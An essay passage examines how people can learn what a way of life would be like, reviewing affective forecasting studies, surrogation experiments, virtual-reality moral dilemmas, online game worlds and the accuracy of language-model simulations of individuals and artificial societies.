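Schkade and Kahneman conclude that "Nothing that you focus on will make as much difference as you think." Someone considering a commune will naturally think about common ownership, but she would spend many of her days there on ordinary things like cooking, gossip and colds. The study is only indirect evidence about her, because its students made predictions about someone similar to themselves and none of them had to move.

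Schkade and Kahneman also asked 119 students about the moods of people with paraplegia. Students who had never known anyone with the condition thought bad moods were more common than good ones (43% to 32%). Those with a paraplegic friend or relative thought good moods were more common (53% to 20%). Schkade and Kahneman again attribute the error to misplaced attention, but Walsh and Ayton (2009) describe evidence for a different cause. Exercises that made people think about how they would adapt to a health condition reduced the error, which suggests that they had failed to foresee getting used to it.

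Adaptation has limits, though. The psychologist Richard Lucas (2007) used German and British surveys that question the same people every year to track life satisfaction before and after people became disabled. It dropped considerably and recovered little. Outsiders may therefore exaggerate the loss, but it is real.

Panel surveys can also test predictions about life as a whole. The economists Reto Odermatt and Alois Stutzer (2019) used German data in which people rated their current life satisfaction and predicted what it would be in five years. Newly married people tended to overestimate their future satisfaction and newly widowed people tended to underestimate it, partly because neither group foresaw how much they would adapt. These people had already entered their new lives when they made their predictions, so an enthusiastic recruit in her first months at a commune may be just as wrong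 about her fifth year.

### Are the errors partly an artefact?

Linda Levine, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, thinks the usual method makes people look worse at forecasting their feelings than they are. Researchers ask someone to imagine an event and predict how happy she will be "in general". After the event, they ask how happy she is in general, without mentioning the event. She may have taken the first question to mean how she would feel about the event, in which case researchers are comparing answers to two different questions.

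Levine, Lench and colleagues (2012), in *Accuracy and Artifact*, compared the predicted and reported happiness of 394 students who had a favourite in the 2008 American presidential election. When asked afterwards about their happiness in general, Barack Obama's supporters were less happy than they had predicted, by about half a standard deviation, and John McCain's supporters were happier than predicted, by almost one and a half. But McCain's supporters had accurately predicted how happy they would feel about Obama's election, and Obama's supporters had slightly underestimated their happiness about it. The correlation between prediction and report was 0.89 for the specific question and 0.30 for the general one. The 0.89 is high partly because one side expected to be pleased and the other didn't.

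In a second study of 200 students, at least three-quarters of those who answered the general question said they had understood it as a question about the election result. Levine and colleagues recognized that thinking too much about the event might itself have caused this misreading. So in a third study, on exam grades, they first asked students how they would feel about the grade and whether it would affect their overall mood. Students who then answered the general question rated how they expected to feel after a disappointing grade at 5.14 out of 9, compared with 4.33 without the extra questions. Clarifying the question reduced the overestimate, so misunderstanding seems to account for part of it.

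Levine and colleagues also pooled earlier studies in a meta-analysis, which drew the sharpest criticism. Wilson and Gilbert (2013), in *The impact bias is alive and well*, objected that it left out many contrary studies, misclassified studies, merged conditions designed to have opposite effects, and miscoded some results. Levine and colleagues replied in *Like Schrödinger’s Cat, the Impact Bias Is Both Dead and Alive* that the pattern stayed the same after the exclusions and recodings Wilson and Gilbert wanted.

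The two sides disagree less than these titles suggest. Levine never denied that people overestimate how much an event will affect their general happiness. In a summary for the US National Science Foundation, she and Heather Lench report preliminary evidence that people overestimate how often and how long they will have a feeling, but predict its strength far better. Doré and colleagues (2016) found that people could predict quite accurately, years ahead, how they would feel about the attacks of 11 September 2001. In a diary study that Levine and colleagues cite, people still felt intense anger and sadness about those attacks a few months later, although their everyday moods were no worse than before.

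For someone choosing a way of life, both kinds of feeling matter. She may know well how she would feel when she thought about having given up her savings, but she is much less likely to know how often she would think about it or what an ordinary day would be like. A member of the community could tell her these things, if she asked the right question.

### Asking a stranger

Gilbert proposes relying less on imagination and asking someone who has just had the experience. *The surprising power of neighborly advice* (Gilbert, Killingsworth and colleagues, 2009) reports two experiments on whether this works.

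In the first experiment, 33 women went on five-minute speed dates with eight men, all of them students. According to the abstract, 25 women made predictions, presumably because the first woman to meet each man only rated her date. Some women first saw the man's photograph and a profile, which according to Time gave his name, age, height, home town and favourites such as a film, a song and a food. Others saw only how much another woman had enjoyed her date with him, on a scale from 1 to 100. Each woman predicted how much she would enjoy the date and then saw the other kind of information, so that everyone went into the date knowing the same things.

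The women who predicted from a stranger's rating were wrong by about half as much as those who used the profile, according to National Geographic's *To predict what will make you happy, ask a stranger*. Yet three-quarters of the women thought the profile would have given them the better prediction for the date they had just had, and 84% thought it would for a future date. Even after the experiment, women in both groups preferred to have the profile next time, according to Harvard Magazine's *Pleasure by Proxy* (2010).

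In the second experiment, 88 students wrote a story that would supposedly reveal which of three personality types they were. Half read full descriptions of the types and predicted how they would feel about being told they were each one. The other half made their prediction after seeing only how one student, from a separate group of 25, had felt on being told they were the worst type. Every participant was then told they were that type, which was described as including people who give up their beliefs to be content. The predictions based on another student's reaction had 63% less error. Another 63 students, who only heard about the experiment, expected the descriptions to be much more useful than another student's reaction.

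The same researchers later got the same results with Koreans, according to another summary for the National Science Foundation. They also found that people expect a friend's report to be more useful than a stranger's, even when the two are equally useful. If people are this reluctant to learn from others, the benefits of a value experiment will spread more slowly than Mill hoped.

In the Harvard Gazette's *Do you know what makes you happy?* (2009), Gilbert says that another person's enjoyment is a better guide than any knowledge of the experience itself. His experiments don't support a claim that broad. A list of favourite films and foods is little help in predicting how enjoyable five minutes of conversation will be, and a richer description might have done better. A rating also gives a rough idea of how people score such dates, which a profile can't provide. And because every woman had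 seen the rating before she met the man, it may have been accurate partly because it influenced how much she enjoyed the date.

### From a five-minute date to a way of life

Gilbert's main reason for trusting strangers' reports is that people are alike. He points out that almost everyone prefers warmth to cold and friends to enemies, so an alien who knew one person's likes and dislikes would know a great deal about the species. That similarity may be enough to make reports about speed dates and cruises reliable, but people differ much more over celibacy, silence or sharing money.

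Suppose half of those who join a community would rate the life there at 90 out of 100 and the other half at 30. A newcomer who believes one randomly chosen member will be exactly right half the time and off by 60 points the other half, for an average error of 30. If she averages many reports, she will predict 60 and be off by 30 whichever group she belongs to. Her own guess will be more accurate than either method if it is usually within 30 points. As in Moss's childbirth example, she needs to know which members she resembles, and the dissatisfied may have left before she could ask them.

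She also needs reports from people who are having the experience now or have just had it, because, as Gilbert told Harvard Magazine, people are poor at remembering how happy they were. Such reports are easy to get for a cruise. But a man who has been a monk for twenty years is a convert, like Paul's vampires, and one who left ten years ago has to rely on his memory. An interviewer could avoid the memory problem, though not the effects of conversion, by questioning the same monks every year from the day they arrived.

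The order of the questions can distort the answers too. Schkade and Kahneman describe a study that asked students how happy they were and how many dates they had had in the past month. The answers correlated at 0.12 when the happiness question came first and at 0.66 when it came second. If a visitor spends an hour asking members about their commune and then asks whether they are happy, their answers may mostly reflect how they feel about the commune.

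Even a perfect measure of enjoyment would miss much of what a value experiment is meant to find out. A free citizen of Aristotle's Athens could truthfully report that he enjoyed a life that depended on slaves, and a stranger who believed him would probably have enjoyed that life too. But his report would not show whether the life was just. Villagers who abolish private property want to know whether the arrangement is fair and whether anyone bears an unnoticed burden. To find out, they would have to ask people who benefit little from it, including some who never joined.

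Surrogation also requires someone to have had the experience already. One family's report can help many others avoid the same mistake if they heed it, but the first parents to raise a child by a new method have no such reports to consult.

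## What can a virtual world teach the people who enter it?

A designer may be able to simulate a way of life that nobody has yet lived, so that people can try it. In virtual reality (VR), the scene changes as people move, and they often feel that they are really there, a feeling psychologists call "presence".

In the blog post *Experiments in Virtual Philosophy*, the American philosopher Erick Ramirez argues that VR can do better than thought experiments. Moods and hidden biases affect people's choices without their noticing, and people can't deliberately imagine an influence they don't notice. Two people who imagine a runaway tram may also picture quite different victims. In VR they see the same victims, and their moods and biases can affect their choices as usual.

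### Do people act in VR as they say they would?

Indrajeet Patil and colleagues (2014) gave 40 people written and virtual versions of the trolley problem. On average, participants sacrificed one person to save several in 95% of the virtual cases and 76% of the written ones, according to Pucci and Gagliardi's review of 29 papers, *Moral dilemmas in virtual reality* (2025). Immersion can't explain the gap, because Patil's participants used an ordinary computer monitor, as Rueda notes in *Hit by the Virtual Trolley* (2022).

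Kathryn Francis and colleagues (2016) tested a harder case, the footbridge dilemma, in which the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Twenty people read a description of the dilemma. Another 20 stood on a virtual bridge and had ten seconds to decide whether to push the man by using a joystick. Only 20% of the readers called pushing acceptable and 10% said they would do it, but 70% of those on the virtual bridge pushed. A second study, with 62 people, found a similar gap (63% against 10%).

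Patil and Francis both suggest that people who can see the scene pay more attention to the five deaths they would allow. Sylvia Terbeck and colleagues (2021) found some support for this. People in VR justified their choices by talking about the people in danger, while people who read the dilemma talked more about the consequences for themselves. But when Maćkiewicz and colleagues (2023) made it more obvious what would happen if participants did nothing, participants pushed no more often. Perhaps people push in VR because they know that nobody will die.

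An experiment with mice is evidence against that explanation. Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed people two cages, one holding five mice and the other holding one. The five would get a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. No mouse was shocked, but participants didn't know that. Among them, 84% pressed the button, while 66% of a separate group who imagined the situation said they would. So when people believed the harm was real, their choices shifted in the same direction as in VR. Their answers to a set of written dilemmas did not predict who would press. Still, redirecting a shock between mice is much less disturbing than pushing a man to his death, and nobody can ethically check the footbridge result against reality.

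VR doesn't always change how people answer moral dilemmas. In a study of traffic dilemmas by Sütfeld and colleagues (2019), people made much the same choices in VR as on paper. Some virtual behaviour also reveals little about people's values. Samuel and colleagues (2020) gave 32 drivers two seconds to react to five pedestrians in their path. Only 43% spared the five when the alternative was to hit one pedestrian, and only 62.5% did when the alternative was to hit nobody. The others presumably didn't want to run five people over but reacted too slowly.

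Patil's experiment offers a hint about whether people learn something from acting, because its participants took the written and virtual versions in different orders. Those who began with the written cases often switched to sacrificing the one in the virtual cases, while those who began with the virtual cases tended to give the same answers on paper afterwards. They may have learned something from the virtual cases and applied it to the written ones, or they may only have wanted to look consistent.

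The computer scientist Mel Slater and colleagues (2006) adapted the psychologist Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s to a virtual world. In Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told participants to give a man stronger and stronger electric shocks for wrong answers. The man was an actor. Most participants in the best-known version went on to the maximum shock. Slater's 34 participants gave shocks to a woman they knew was virtual. All 11 who communicated with her only by text gave every shock. Of the 23 who could see and hear her protest, six stopped early.

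We learn little about obedience from the 17 who carried on, because they had good reason to think they were harming nobody. The participants' distress is more informative. When the woman fell silent, one participant called "Hello? Hello?" and told the experimenter, apparently worried, that she wasn't answering. In interviews afterwards, all the participants said the experience had given them negative feelings, and many said their own reactions had surprised them.

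### Too unreal to inform, or real enough to harm

Ramirez and his colleague Scott LaBarge built virtual versions of several thought experiments but couldn't find a way to simulate the footbridge problem. They argue in *Ethical issues with simulating the Bridge problem in VR* (2020) that nobody can simulate it both successfully and ethically.

They say that to show what someone would really do, a simulation must give her "virtually real" experiences, which she treats as if they were real. Presence isn't enough, since a player can feel present on a castle wall and still kill the attackers for points. The scene must look and feel as it would to someone with a human body, and it must follow the rules she expects of the actual world. In Francis's simulation, the bridge stood in a bare landscape with no path leading to it. The large man didn't react to anything, even being pushed. A voice from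 nowhere announced that pushing him would save the others.

Better design could fix most of these faults, but the voice is harder to fix. In the original story, the person on the bridge comes up with the idea of using the man's body on her own. Ramirez and LaBarge expect that few people in a realistic simulation would think of it, and anyone who suggests it to them takes on part of the responsibility.

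If a designer solved this problem, the participant would have an experience much like killing a man or watching five people die. Ramirez and LaBarge think that if it would be wrong to inflict an experience on someone in real life, it would also be wrong to inflict a virtually real copy of it, at least without her consent. But a full warning would change how she behaved, and if sensitive people were excluded, the results would apply only to less sensitive people. Ramirez and LaBarge also worry that the simulation would damage her character by teaching her to see other people as tools.

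Rueda replies that in later experiments by Francis, participants pushed against a robotic device or a human-like sculpture, which is more realistic than a joystick. He points out that 15 of 365 participants in an early virtual trolley study quit because of distress or discomfort, so Ramirez and LaBarge should object to the ordinary trolley case as well. But distress isn't trauma, and he thinks only follow-up studies could show lasting harm. Nor has anyone shown that pushing a virtual man makes people treat others as tools. If it did, the 40% or so who refuse to push might develop better characters. Rueda would reduce the risks by warning participants, letting them leave without losing their pay, offering psychological help and increasing their reward.

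Rueda is right that evidence of lasting harm is missing, though paying people more doesn't make an experience less harmful. The dilemma also applies much less to trials of everyday life. A simulated village meeting needs no mysterious voice and is unlikely to traumatise anyone. But the worth of some values shows mainly in bad times. To test a village's promise to look after its dying members, a designer would have to make someone's death convincing.

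The philosophers Michael Madary and Thomas Metzinger proposed rules for such research in *Real Virtuality* (2016). They would forbid any VR experiment that would foreseeably cause serious or lasting harm. They say researchers should screen participants for psychiatric vulnerabilities and tell them that VR can have lasting effects on behaviour, some of them still unknown. Madary and Metzinger don't want to forbid every experiment with unknown risks, because then nobody could find out what long immersion does to people.

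Researchers have reported several experiments in which VR affected people's later behaviour. People who had inhabited an aged version of their own body set aside more money for retirement. Others flew through a virtual city like Superman and were afterwards more likely to help pick up spilled pens. Small studies of this kind often fail to replicate. If the effects are real, however, they complicate any attempt to test a value in VR, because the experience could change a visitor's priorities without giving her a reason to change them. Flying over a city doesn't give anyone a reason to be kinder, but she could come home kinder and mistakenly believe she had discovered something about how to live.

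### Using VR to find out what you value

VR might show people which values they have, even if it can't show which values are good. *Virtual Reality as a Path to Self-Knowledge* (Schwengerer, 2023) starts from an example by the philosopher Krista Lawlor. Katherine has a child and isn't sure whether she wants another. She imagines soothing a baby at night or putting tiny shoes on its feet, and notices how she feels. She then infers the desire that best explains her feelings.

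The weakness of this method is that Katherine controls what she imagines, so she may pick only the pleasant scenes. Similarly, a man who likes to think of himself as honest may imagine refusing a profitable lie that he would in fact tell. Schwengerer suggests putting them in virtual scenes instead. Other people could choose the scenes, so the man could not avoid the awkward ones, and they could tell him if his behaviour didn't match his account of himself.

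Schwengerer says that people at the edge of a virtual precipice feel their hearts race before they can remind themselves that it isn't there. Designers can therefore get honest reactions from people who might otherwise treat the virtual world as a game by surprising them and giving them little time to think.

This may work well for fears and temptations, but it may not work as well for considered values. Someone who flinches at a stranger may reject the flinch as soon as he notices it, and Schwengerer leaves open whether quick reactions or later reflection reveal a person's real attitude. Designers can also mislead people, for instance with a virtual baby that always settles within five minutes. Katherine has an advantage over Paul's childless woman because she has already been a parent, and the scenes can remind her what it was like. Even if she finds out what she wants, she still has to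 ask whether it is worth wanting. For example, a man may learn in VR that he cares more about status than about his friends, but this gives him no reason to think status is worth wanting.

### Online worlds as laboratories

Many values concern how people live together, so one person in a headset can't test them alone. The American economist Edward Castronova proposed using online games as laboratories for studying whole societies. Game companies often run many copies of the same world, each with its own players, so a researcher could change one rule in some of the copies and compare the results. His paper "On the Research Value of Large Games" (2006) describes how players of the fantasy game EverQuest set up their own markets. The maps were identical, but players in different copies settled on different places to trade. This suggests that the location was partly an accident of history, which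 is very hard to show with real cities.

With a grant of about $250,000, Castronova's team began to build Arden, a world based on Shakespeare's plays. He admitted that the first version wasn't much fun, and the team turned to a more conventional game with monsters. For the experiment, they randomly assigned 43 players to two copies of the game for a month. The copies differed only in the price of a healing potion, which was twice as high in one as in the other. Players in the copy with the higher price bought 43% fewer potions.

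Economists already knew that people buy less of something when its price rises. The experiment tested whether players in a fantasy world behave like ordinary buyers, and in this respect they did. The same method could compare taxes, voting rules or forms of property, because the computer can record every trade and vote, though not whether the players' lives went better. Arden's first version also shows that people will leave a dull world, so a researcher would struggle to keep enough players in one that tested austerity or patience.

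LambdaMOO, a text-based world that Pavel Curtis started at a Xerox research centre in 1990, came closer to an experiment in living. It had thousands of members and a few administrators called wizards. In late 1992 Curtis announced that the wizards would stop settling quarrels and deal only with technical matters. A few months later, one member used a program to make it look as though other people's characters were performing degrading sexual acts in a public room. The journalist Julian Dibbell described what followed in "A Rape in Cyberspace" (1993). Members argued about what to do but had no way to decide, and one wizard eventually deleted the offender's account on his own authority. Curtis then introduced petitions and binding votes. In 1996 the wizards took back the power to make social decisions, saying that they had never really been able to separate these from technical ones.

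The members of LambdaMOO learned, as its founder hadn't expected, that they couldn't protect one another without any government, and that whoever controlled the machine still had the final say. Living people played the characters, so the injuries and arguments were real, which computer-generated inhabitants could not have guaranteed. But punishment was weaker than in a village, because the offender soon came back under another name.

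### What a visitor lacks

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank, believing it was all real. He thought most of us would refuse to plug in for life, because we want to do certain things and not just feel as if we were doing them. When Felipe De Brigard (2010) asked students to suppose they had been in such a machine all along, only about half wanted to leave. So people may be reluctant to plug in partly because they are attached to the life they already have. But the students who would leave seem to care about more than how their lives feel.

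A visitor to a virtual world can't test values that depend on more than her own experience. Suppose she spends a month there as a doctor, treating computer-generated patients. She may find out whether she enjoys the work. But if medicine is worthwhile because sick people recover, her month lacked what makes it worthwhile, since none of her patients were real.

A virtual world shared with other people is better in this respect, because friendships formed there are real. Voting rules and ways of running a meeting can also carry over to a virtual world fairly well. Other values are harder to learn about there because visitors have so little to lose. A player can easily be brave when she will come back to life, and generous when she doesn't need her gold to buy food. Researchers can raise the stakes by paying people according to what they earn in the game, but they can't reasonably put anyone's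 home or health at risk.

A player also doesn't depend on the other inhabitants for her real food or care. In a village with common property, a member relies on her neighbours when she is ill and goes short if they are lazy. A virtual commune is therefore a poor test of mutual aid, common ownership, and the loyalty that people develop when they can't manage without each other.

Keeping marriage vows, raising children and handing down a tradition take years of commitment. A virtual world cannot shorten those years for living visitors, though real pilot communities run short of time too. A designer can make a virtual child grow up in an afternoon, but the visitor will still have had only that afternoon in which to get tired of the child or forgive him.

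Finally, the visitor knows that she is in a trial. This matters most for values such as honesty when nobody is looking, because she may suspect that she is being watched. It also matters for unconditional love and religious devotion, which are hard to combine with the thought that everything will end in a few days. Nozick's machine would remove this difficulty by making her forget that she had entered, but then she couldn't use her right to leave the experiment, because she wouldn't know that she was in one.

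## How well do AI simulations of people and societies match real ones?

Unlike living visitors, simulated participants could spend whole lifetimes in a trial without being told it is one. An experimenter could in principle simulate forty years of village life overnight, then restart the village with a different property law and compare the results. But we could learn about people from the comparison only if the programs behaved as people do.

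### From simple rules to language models

Social scientists simulated societies long before language models existed. In an agent-based model, a programmer gives many simple agents a few rules and watches what happens when they interact. The American economist Thomas Schelling built the most famous one around 1970. Its agents belong to two groups and occupy a grid like a chessboard with some empty squares. Each agent has up to eight neighbours and moves to an empty square if fewer than, say, a third of them belong to its own group.

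Suppose an agent has six neighbours and stays because two of them are from its own group. Then one of those two moves away. Only one of the remaining five is now from its group, so the agent moves too. That last neighbour from its group now has one fewer similar neighbour and may move next. After many such moves the grid usually splits into large uniform blocks, although every agent would have stayed in a mixed neighbourhood.

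The model shows that mild preferences can produce sharp segregation, but not that they did so in any actual city. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, note that the model leaves out structural racism and redlining, the practice of denying loans to people in black neighbourhoods. Several mechanisms can also produce the same pattern. Many social scientists doubted that agents with two or three rules could represent people at all.

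Large language models (LLMs), which learn from enormous amounts of text to predict the next word, seem to answer that last complaint. A programmer can use one to play a villager by running it in a loop:

1. **Persona.** The programmer describes the villager's age, job, character and relationships.
2. **Memory.** The program keeps a diary of what the agent sees, hears and does.
3. **Retrieval.** The diary soon grows too long to use in full, so the program picks out the entries that bear on the present moment. In *Lyfe Agents* (2023), an agent about to answer an interviewer starts from the 15 memories most relevant to the first question.
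4. **Planning.** The model writes the agent a plan for the day and revises it when something unexpected happens.
5. **Action.** The model chooses what the agent does or says. The program updates the village, for example by marking a toilet as occupied, and adds the event to the diaries of the agents who noticed it. Then the loop starts again.

In 2023 Joon Sung Park, a computer scientist at Stanford, and his colleagues used a loop like this to run a simulated village of 25 agents called Smallville. They gave one agent the idea of throwing a Valentine's Day party. The agents passed on invitations by themselves, and five came to the party. To evaluate the agents, the researchers interviewed them and had crowd workers judge how believable their answers were. But a simulation can be believable and still misrepresent how people behave.

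### Copies of real people

A stricter test is to simulate particular people and compare their answers with those of their simulations. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) used an AI interviewer to question 1,052 American adults about their lives for about two hours each. They then gave a language model each transcript and told it to imitate that person. The people and their simulations answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, took a personality test, played five economic games and took part in five published experiments. The people repeated these tasks two weeks later.

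The researchers needed the second round because people don't always give the same answer twice, and it would be unfair to expect a copy to match someone better than she matches herself. The first version of the study reported that copies based on interviews were 85% accurate on the survey. As *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains, this meant the copies matched people's answers 85% as often as people matched their own, not 85% of the time. Park and colleagues have since rerun the study with Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model from Anthropic. The table's last column divides each score by 79.5%, the rate at which people matched their own answers.

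| Source of the prediction | Survey answers matched | Relative to people's own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 44% |
| The most common answer to each question | 59.3% | 75% |
| Copy based on demographic facts | 60.4% | 76% |
| Copy based on the interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Copy based on the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% | 92% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

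The last column overstates how well the copies did, because a program that knew nothing about anyone and always gave the most popular answer would score 75%. The best copies still closed two-thirds of the gap between that score and people's own consistency, which is impressive.

The copies did much worse in the games, in which people played for real money and chose, for example, how much to share with a stranger or pay into a common pot. No copy predicted a player's choices better than the group average did, and adding interviews and surveys to the demographic facts didn't help. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may show how people see themselves but not what they do when generosity costs them something. This failure matters more for testing common ownership than the success with the survey does. In the five experiments, the best copies were good at predicting which effects would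 be larger, but typically overestimated their size almost fivefold.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, tested copies on less familiar questions. They built "digital twins" of Americans from each person's answers to more than 500 questions, then gave 1,784 people and their twins 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, from attitudes to hiring by algorithm to willingness to share misinformation. On average, the correlation between people's answers and their twins' was only 0.20. They also scored how close each twin's answer came to the person's, with 1 as a perfect match. Twins scored 0.748, but the same model scored 0.734 with no information about the person, and random answers scored 0.629. Other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, did not raise the correlation above about 0.23.

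These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies used different questions and different models. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interviews but still largely predicted attitudes from other attitudes, while Peng and colleagues deliberately included new kinds of study. Peng's twins resembled the generic model more than they resembled the people they were based on. With Opus 5.5, Park's best copies matched their own person 73% of the time and a generic copy 64%. It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from the newer model and how much from easier questions.

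In *Centaur* (2024, published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues tried to predict human choices in general rather than copy individuals. They further trained an open language model from Meta on 10.7 million choices that 60,092 people had made in 160 psychology experiments. When tested on people outside the training data, Centaur typically gave the choice a person actually made a probability of about 64%, compared with about 57% for specialised psychological models (geometric means calculated from the published scores). The further training also improved predictions on unfamiliar tasks, for example when a story about spaceships was changed to one about magic carpets, or when a third option was added to a choice between two.

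A simulated village would need this ability to cope with new situations, but a third option in a gambling task is a much smaller change than a society without money. Peng and colleagues also tried basing their twins on Centaur, which did worse than GPT. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) challenges the inference that Centaur thinks like a human because it predicts human behavior well. If a model gives the same answers as people without thinking as they do, its successes are a poor guide to where it will fail.

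### Artificial societies in 2026

Recent artificial societies are far larger than Smallville. *AIvilization v0* (Fan, Zhang et al., 2026) describes a public online world with tens of thousands of agents. Its markets settled into statistical patterns found in real markets, and its agents divided into richer and poorer according to their education and opportunities. In *TerraLingua* (2026), agents built institutions and wrote down norms when they faced environmental pressure, had limited memories and could leave things behind for others to use. The paper proposes using such worlds to explore how a new law would change behaviour, or whether a system of government would reduce conflict.

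These patterns are hard to interpret. A simulated economy may become unequal because its rules would make almost any agents unequal, or because the language model was trained on text about inequality. *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (2025), the journal version of Larooij and Törnberg's review, calls the second possibility data leakage, in which the agents seem to discover something that social scientists had already published.

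*Artificial Institutions* (2026) reports a more controlled experiment, in which four AI buyers trade with four AI sellers. Changing only the rules of trade altered the results about as much as large differences between families of language models do. So the agents do respond to institutions, which is necessary for testing institutions with them. But if the choice of model matters as much as the rules, two experimenters could test the same rule with different models and reach opposite conclusions.

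Wording may also affect how well simulated people match real ones. *Predicting the scale limits of social mechanisms in agent societies* (2026) warns that a language model may respond differently to a count, a percentage and a story about a named person, even when they convey the same fact. For example, agents told that 12 of their 40 neighbours skipped the harvest might act differently from agents told that 30% did. People are sensitive to wording too, but not necessarily in the same way.

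Many researchers have not checked for such problems. Larooij and Törnberg reviewed 35 studies of societies of language-model agents. Fifteen relied entirely on subjective judgements of whether the behaviour looked right, and some studies asked a language model to judge. Most drew their conclusions from a single run, and none tested thoroughly how much the results depended on the settings. Larooij and Törnberg argue that a simulation has to be accurate about whatever the experimenter wants to find out. For example, if a simulated social network is meant to test a new way of ranking posts, realistic posts don't help much unless the simulated users react to them as people would.

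Research on AI social simulation is growing faster than its standards. *The Silicon Society Cookbook* (2026) reports that a Google Scholar search for "LLM social simulation" already returned 4,200 results for 2026 by the end of March. Some researchers are more careful. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026), for example, has an analysis plan published before the first run and public records of all 9,115 runs.

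### The case for optimism

Anthis, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method*, think researchers can overcome these difficulties. Some of their best evidence is a 2024 study by Hewitt and colleagues of 70 experiments on representative samples of Americans. GPT-4's predictions of the experiments' effects correlated with the actual effects at 0.91, after adjustment for measurement error. Laypeople's predictions correlated at 0.84, and experts did about as well as GPT-4 on the studies they had forecast. But Anthis and colleagues note that Hewitt's team did not report how GPT-4 did on the results that people found hard to predict, where a simulation would be most useful.

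Later work suggests that simulations will improve, though unevenly. *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (2026) reports on 85 models trained with different amounts of computing power. Models trained with more computing power simulated most opinions and behaviour better, especially for populations well represented on the English-language web. But the extra computing power did not make them match people's aversion to risk. That is a serious gap for anyone simulating a commune, because recruits may have to hand over their savings.

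Current systems can also beat simpler methods, but not always by much. In *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026), a model small enough to run on a laptop got the direction of differences between groups right 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographic facts. (A model that predicted no differences would score 50%.) On questions left out of its training, about 4.5% of the simulated answers would have to change to match the real distribution, compared with about 5.6% if the national figure were used instead.

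Anthis and colleagues recommend using simulations now for pilot and exploratory studies, where a misleading result does little harm. They consider large policy experiments one of the hardest uses, and suggest testing parts of such a simulation on real people. A community's founder could simulate a whole village, then check a few of the simulation's predictions by asking forty volunteers to share a kitchen for a month. That seems sensible, but it wouldn't test effects that appear only after years or among thousands of people.

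### Why a way of life is harder to predict than a survey

Language models are trained on a lot of text about the societies that surveys cover, but much less about life under rules that nobody has tried. Peng and colleagues found a small example of the difference this makes. People tend to stick with whichever option is already selected for them. The digital twins did this strongly in a well-known test of the tendency but not in a newly designed one, probably because the model's training data included descriptions of the well-known test. Simulated members of a commune might similarly re-enact what people have written about past communes.

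Park and colleagues raised accuracy on the General Social Survey to 75.2% by training an open model on other participants' answers to the same questions, but nobody can collect such answers from a society that doesn't exist yet. *SocioVerse2* (2026), which describes a simulation with 19,235 agents, cautions that agents may over-represent English-speaking and Western views. It also cautions that researchers need outside evidence before claiming that a simulated cause would have the same effect in the real world.

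Agents also differ from one another less than real people do. The survey answers of Park's demographic copies had only 70% as much spread as real people's, and those of the best copies had 87%. This could matter a great deal in a village, where a few very lazy or very zealous members can cause most of the trouble. Suppose people's willingness to work follows a bell curve, and anyone more than two standard deviations below the average does no work at all. A village of 1,000 would have about 23 such people. A simulation with 87% of the real spread would have about 11, and one with 70% would have only about two. An experimenter might then conclude the village could manage without a rule against shirking.

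Another problem is that companies train language models to be helpful and agreeable. Anthis and colleagues cite evidence that GPT-4 is more trusting than people are in trust games. Peng's twins were more likely than their human counterparts to say that people are fair, and more willing to pay taxes for everyone's healthcare. A village of such agents would probably make mutual aid look easier than it is. But the experimenter can't assume that real people would be more selfish than the agents. In Park's games, the copies came closer than people did to making the choices that would earn them the most, while the trained open model was too generous.

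Small errors can also grow over the years. If 5% of a real community's members leave each year but only 3% of the simulated members do, the simulation is off by two percentage points after one year. After twenty years, 54% of the simulated founders would still be there, compared with 36% of the real ones. In practice the error could grow faster, because each departure leaves more work for those who stay and gives them a reason to leave too.

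Long simulations are also expensive. *SocioVerse2*'s simulation needed about 275,000 calls to a language model for 15 steps, even though the program handled similar agents together. At that rate, simulating twenty years in daily steps would take more than 130 million calls. Experimenters can save money by making each step a month or a year, but the simulation then leaves out the daily quarrels and kindnesses that may decide whether a community lasts.

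### Predicting behaviour and judging a life

Suppose researchers solved all these problems, and a simulation correctly predicted what people in a new community would do and say, including who would work, quarrel or leave, and what members would tell an interviewer. Would these predictions be evidence about whether the members' lives would be good?

An accurate simulation would teach us some of what we learn by living by a value. People often hold a value partly because of what they believe about its effects. Someone may favour common property because she expects it to make people generous. If an accurate simulation showed members keeping count of one another's hours and hiding food, she would have a reason to reconsider without anyone having gone hungry. This is the kind of surprise that Anderson found in Mill's early life, although here it would concern only what people do.

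The members' statements about their happiness are harder to use. Even a perfect prediction of them would be only as useful as asking real members, who may have been converted by the life or have made the best of one they can't leave. An imperfect prediction may be even less useful, because much of what people write about unfamiliar lives is guesswork by outsiders, like the Midwesterners' guesses about Californians. A model trained on such guesses might give a simulated villager the feelings outsiders expect her to have.

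A simulation may also get comparisons right and still misjudge how people feel. Peng and colleagues imagine two people with similar demographics who rate their feeling of lacking control at 2 and 4 out of 7. Simulated twins based on demographic facts might answer 3 for both, while twins based on more information about each person might answer 3 and 5. The second pair of answers correctly identifies who feels less in control, but each answer is one point too high. Founders could use such twins to learn which villagers would be least content, but not whether any would be content enough to make the village worth building.

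Someone also has to decide which behaviour counts in a community's favour. Suppose the simulated members work short hours, argue in meetings three nights a week and rarely leave. One founder might take the meetings as a sign that members care about their village, while another thinks they take up too many evenings. Rerunning the simulation wouldn't settle this, because the founders already agree about what would happen. In a real village, the members would have their own views about the meetings, and living there might change those views. Popper and Hänni's moral experimenter learns from such changes in herself. A simulated villager can produce a sentence about having come to value the meetings, but unless the agents are conscious, nobody has learned this by attending them.

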